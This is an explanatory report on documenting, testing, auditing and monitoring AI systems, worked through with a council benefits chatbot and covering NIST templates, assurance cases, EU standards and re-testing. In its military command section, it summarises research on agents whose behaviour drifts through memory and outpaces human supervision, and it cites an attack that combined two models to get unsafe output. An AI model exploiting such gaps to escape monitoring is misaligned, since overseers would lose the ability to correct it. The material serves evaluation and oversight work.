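| Deviations | The chatbot stalled, and the testers sent 12 questions again | Whether the second attempts replaced wrong answers |
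| Decision | Release for general questions, signed by the head of the benefits service | Who accepted the remaining risk, and on what terms |

The deviation could change the result, because the chatbot passes with 2 errors in 700 and fails with 3. If one of the 12 first answers was wrong and the testers kept only the second answer, the pass is a mistake. The council should therefore keep both sets of answers.

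The auditor also has to choose which answers to re-mark. If the advisers missed one error and she re-marks 100 answers at random, she has about one chance in seven of finding it. She would do better to start with the answers on which the two advisers disagreed. Suppliers retire old models, so she may not be able to run the test again, and the saved answers could be the only remaining evidence of how that version behaved.

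### NIST's documentation templates

NIST has drafted a common format for the public part of such a record. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) provides one template for datasets and another for models. The model template has eight main fields: identity, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and monitoring, and governance. A more detailed "default profile" divides these into subfields.

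Test results go under "Evaluation", which has fields for the method, test datasets, metrics and scores, known limitations, confidence intervals, and any outside evaluators and the access they had. Version numbers go under "Identity". Monitoring methods, the change log, incident reports and retirement plans go under "Maintenance".

Few of these fields are compulsory. The basic template requires a company only to identify the model, and makes evaluation optional. The default profile recommends evaluation but leaves measures of uncertainty optional. A company could therefore publish a conforming document with no test results, or one that reports 97% accuracy with no margin of error. Neither version has a dedicated field for the threshold, deviations from the test plan or the release decision, so a reader may not be able to tell whether a reported score was good enough.

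The templates are this flexible because they have to suit every kind of organisation. Anyone can write a stricter profile that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory. For example, the ministry responsible for housing benefit could require every council to publish its threshold and upper bound.

A more serious gap is that the templates cover only datasets and models, and define a model as its architecture and parameters. The council's 2 errors in 700 came from testing the whole system, and the same model would do much worse if its reference documents contained last year's savings limit. NIST considers documentation practices for whole systems less mature and has left them for later. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center argued before the July draft that many of AI's most significant risks come from how components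 interact, and pointed to several research frameworks for documenting systems. The Center's argument is stronger from a buyer's point of view, because tenants use the whole chatbot and a record of the model alone cannot support a claim about the chatbot.

NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and has said that the next revision may be the final one.

### From records to an assurance case

An assurance case connects test records to specific claims about the chatbot, giving reasons to trust it that the records alone don't provide. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides a case into claims about what must be true, evidence relevant to those claims, and an argument for why evidence from a test applies to the system in use.

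Suppose the council wants to show that the chatbot is fit to answer general eligibility questions until the rules change in April. It could support that claim with four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of eligibility answers misstate a rule | 2 errors in 700; upper bound 0.90% | The council drew the questions at random from last year's enquiries, and this year's should be similar | Tenants may ask about something new |
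| The same is true for people with limited English | No errors in 310 answers; upper bound 0.96% | The questions came from people in this group | Those with the weakest English may never have written to the council |
| Tenants use the version that passed | The release gate's log | The gate refuses every other version | The supplier may alter the model without renumbering it |
| The council will notice a fall in accuracy | Advisers mark 50 live answers a week | A random sample covers common kinds of enquiry | A rare error could continue for months |

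People tend to leave the argument out of test records. The benefits office with the letter-sorting system did not write down its assumption that its archive resembled the incoming post. If it had, a caseworker could have pointed out that the archive was missing handwritten letters.

The last column is useful only if somebody acts on it. The council could address the doubt about version numbers by adding a contract term that forbids unannounced changes, and accept the doubt about new questions until the case expires in April. Each doubt needs a named owner, because if everyone is responsible for it, it will probably still be unresolved next year.

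### What audits and certificates examine

| Review | Who carries it out | What they examine | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | Staff who did not build the system | Anything managers allow, often more than outsiders see | The organisation found no serious fault by its own standards |
| Third-party audit | An outside firm or public body | Whatever the contract or law specifies | The findings within that scope |
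| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | An outside certification body | How an organisation manages AI, including its policies, roles, risk assessments and internal checks | The organisation has a working management system |
| AI Act conformity assessment | Usually the provider, sometimes an approved outside body | One high-risk system, its technical documents and the quality system behind it | The assessor concluded that the system meets the Act's requirements |

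"Independently audited" means little to a buyer who doesn't know the scope. An auditor may have tested the product, inspected the company's procedures or only confirmed that it published a policy. Scope will also matter for the annual audits that Illinois requires from 2028.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), an earlier version of the documentation draft, refers readers to it for broader governance processes. Suppose the chatbot's supplier is certified to the standard, and its procedure requires staff to test every release and a manager to approve the result. The certification auditor picks three releases and finds a signed test report for each. In one of them, the manager accepted an error rate of 8%. The supplier followed its procedure, but the chatbot would fall far short of the council's requirement.

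A certified process is still useful because nobody outside the supplier can examine every update, and a company that always tests will catch more faults than one that tests when it has time. The council should ask for the certificate as evidence of the supplier's habits, and for test results on the exact version it is buying.

### The state of the AI Act's standards

The same distinction applies to EN 18286, the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. It sets out how providers should run the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires for high-risk AI. A company that follows it has a clearer way to show that its process complies, but still has to show separately that its product is accurate and robust. The standard's scope is therefore narrower than the claim that it "changes everything", made in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the European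 standards bodies that wrote the standard.

A standard gains legal effect only when the European Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, even if the standards bodies have already published it. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission checks that the text reflects the law before listing it. A company that follows the listed standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates this step for EN 18286 to 14 October 2026.

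The Commission requested the other standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, and every standard except EN 18286 was still in development in October 2026. But the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones. If the accuracy standard appears in mid-2027 and the Commission needs three months to review it, as it did for EN 18286, makers of stand-alone systems will have only about two months to apply it.

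The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October. It recommends its code of practice instead, but following the code does not create a presumption that a developer complies.

On 27 November the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters because the presumption of conformity gives those who draft a standard considerable influence over what the law requires in practice.

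### When an old result no longer applies

A test result can become misleading even if the software doesn't change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an Epic Systems program that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a 2021 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Finlayson and colleagues attributed the program's false alerts to changes in the patient population during the Covid-19 pandemic.

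Wong and colleagues counted the same program's alerts at 24 American hospitals. Daily alerts rose by 43% after the first Covid patients arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, because severe Covid can cause sepsis. The jump was a good reason to re-test the program, but alert counts alone couldn't show how far accuracy had fallen.

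Agents are harder to track because their behaviour can also change through use. An agent that keeps notes from earlier tasks may treat a claim differently in June than in May, even if its model and version number have not changed.

Richard and colleagues study this problem in military command, where misreading events can lead to deaths. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

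| What testers usually assume | Why agents weaken the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can define the range of possible behaviour | An agent works out its actions as it goes, so similar requests can lead to very different steps |
| They can specify the inputs | The agent chooses what to look up |
| The connected tools and services are fixed | Tools and further agents may join after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | A small early difference can alter every later step |
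| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Stored memory changes behaviour without a new version |
| The objective stays the same | The agent divides goals into smaller ones and reorders them |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents send each other generated text, which no specification fixes in advance |
| A human can supervise | The agent may act too fast, or too opaquely, for anyone to step in |

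One of the study's scenarios shows how test evidence can become outdated without anyone noticing. A system maintains a picture of activity at sea and passes it from one watch to the next. It mixes its own inferences with observations, so the relieving officer can't tell them apart. These inferences affect what the system does next, but because the software hasn't changed, nothing in current practice would prompt a new test.

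Testing the parts separately can also mislead. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which each of two models complied with fewer than 3% of attacks on its own, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43% of the time. The experiment involved deliberate misuse of two models rather than a command system, but it shows why approving each agent is not enough to approve the team.

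### Keeping the evidence current

Richard and colleagues propose first measuring how much an agent's actions ordinarily vary, by running the same tasks many times with the model, settings, tools and starting memory held constant. Once the agent is in use, testers can monitor its actions, such as which tools it chooses, for differences larger than that variation. The researchers also suggest keeping a "frozen reference twin", a copy of the system as approved, and giving it a sample of live inputs.

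The council could do this with the agent that updates rents. Every Friday, it would give the twin 50 of the week's messages in an isolated environment. Suppose two copies of the twin normally disagree on about 2 cases in 50, but the live agent and the twin now disagree on 9. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large. An adviser would then have to read the 9 cases, because the live agent may have learned something useful, for instance that one landlord quotes rents by the week.

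A twin can't detect every problem. If the law changes, the twin and the live agent may both apply the old rule and give matching results. The council also needs the supplier to keep the old model available. A baseline that updates itself can adjust to a slow decline until poor performance looks normal, so Richard and colleagues advise pairing it with a fixed reference.

For changes that monitoring does detect, the proposals include rules for when a shift in behaviour reopens the approval, and plans that authorise a limited range of changes in advance. Where no test can settle a doubt, the proposal is to make someone responsible for it and set conditions under which the approval expires.

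The study's conclusions come from the properties of agents and descriptions of test methods, not from operational tests. Its sources are public documents, mainly American, British and from NATO, and secret programmes may have solved some of these problems. Many of the proposed remedies are untested in military command, and nobody has established how large a change in behaviour should trigger a new approval. The study leaves methods for assessing human supervision to later research, although armed forces rely heavily on supervision when they promise that agents will be safe.

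### Re-testing, monitoring and withdrawal

The council can decide in advance which events require a new test:

- If the supplier changes the model, testers repeat the full test with new questions.
- If staff edit the chatbot's instructions or reference documents, testers first rerun the questions it once got wrong. A failure stops the change, but a pass on this short list is not enough to approve it.
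- If an agent gains a tool, a permission or another agent to work with, testers try the whole combination.
- If different people start using the system, testers draw a sample from their enquiries.
- If the law changes, advisers rewrite the answer key before anyone tests against it.
- If the approval reaches its expiry date, testers repeat the test even though nothing seems to have changed.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start don't count as substantial modifications, so providers have a good reason to plan their updates.

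Monitoring can detect changes that nobody announced. Suppose advisers mark 50 random answers a week and order a full test if they find three errors within four weeks. If the true error rate stays at 0.3%, a given four-week period has about a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the rate jumps to 3%, the advisers have about a 94% chance of detecting it within four weeks. But the chatbot gives 50,000 eligibility answers a year, so about 115 tenants' questions could get wrong answers in that time, which makes monitoring a poor substitute for testing a change before release.

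A complaint may reveal a serious error before the sample does. The incident report should include the conversation, the system version, the harm, how the council found out and what it did in response. The council should also search its logs for other people who got the same answer, because a tenant who wrongly believes she can't claim won't complain. For high-risk systems, the Act as adopted gives providers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. A provider that finds its system doesn't comply must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it.

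Withdrawing a chatbot can also do harm. The council's telephone advisers misstate a rule in 2% of answers, so sending tenants to them instead of a chatbot that gets 1.5% wrong could leave tenants slightly worse off. If most of the chatbot's errors concern lodgers, the council could send only those questions to advisers while the supplier fixes the fault. If it can't tell which answers are wrong, it should switch off the whole chatbot. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to do this without waiting for a meeting.

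### Continuous assurance

Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that document-based audits on fixed dates cannot keep up with AI agents. They want to adopt the cybersecurity practice of using software to check continuously whether protections work. Their scheme links each regulation to a claim, then to a risk or policy, a control, evidence and an audit, whose findings go back to the people in charge. Software marks each piece of evidence as a pass or a fail and combines the results for a system or a whole organisation.

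For the council, the claim might be that tenants can always reach a person. The control is a button that transfers the conversation, and the evidence comes from a program that presses it every hour. If the transfer fails, the claim is false, and the head of the benefits service can see this the same day, whereas an annual audit might not reveal the fault for months.

The approach suits controls with a clear yes-or-no answer. It is less suitable for accuracy, because a program can't reliably judge every answer and a pass doesn't show whether the upper bound was 0.2% or 0.99%. As with the release gate, some failures should also override the combined result.

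Lupo and colleagues compared 13 existing frameworks and found that they relied on documents and lacked the necessary automation. Their own framework earned the rating "posture-ready", but they had designed the benchmark themselves. They also applied it to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, using Australia's AI guardrails. This shows that the steps can be carried out for a real product, but not that continuous checks prevent harm.

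### Cost and the danger of empty paperwork

There seems to be no reliable figure for how much staff time this takes in a small organisation, but the council can estimate its own. If marking an answer takes three minutes, two advisers who each mark all 700 answers will need 70 hours between them. A full test after every monthly update would take 840 hours a year, about half of one adviser's working time. Marking 50 live answers a week would add about 130 hours a year.

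The council could accept updates once a quarter, which would cut the testing to 280 hours a year, though urgent security fixes could not wait. It could also share the work with other councils. If 20 councils used the same chatbot under the same national rules and split the monthly tests, each would spend 42 hours a year on them. Each would still have to check its own website and any local arrangements.

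Templates save some effort. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026) presents NIST's drafts as a starting point for organisations that can't develop their own. But a template makes it easier to produce a document that looks complete when it isn't. A small council with 20 hours to spare should spend most of them marking test answers and only a few filling in the template.

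In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, the engineering counterpart of an assurance case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a formality. An audit that checked only whether the safety case existed would not have found these errors.

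An auditor can avoid this mistake by running some tests herself. She could send 20 of the saved questions to the live chatbot, ask the person on duty to show her how to switch it off, and trace one complaint from the tenant's first message to the correction. With the council's permission, she could also slip ten answers containing last year's savings limit into the advisers' weekly marking and count how many they catch.
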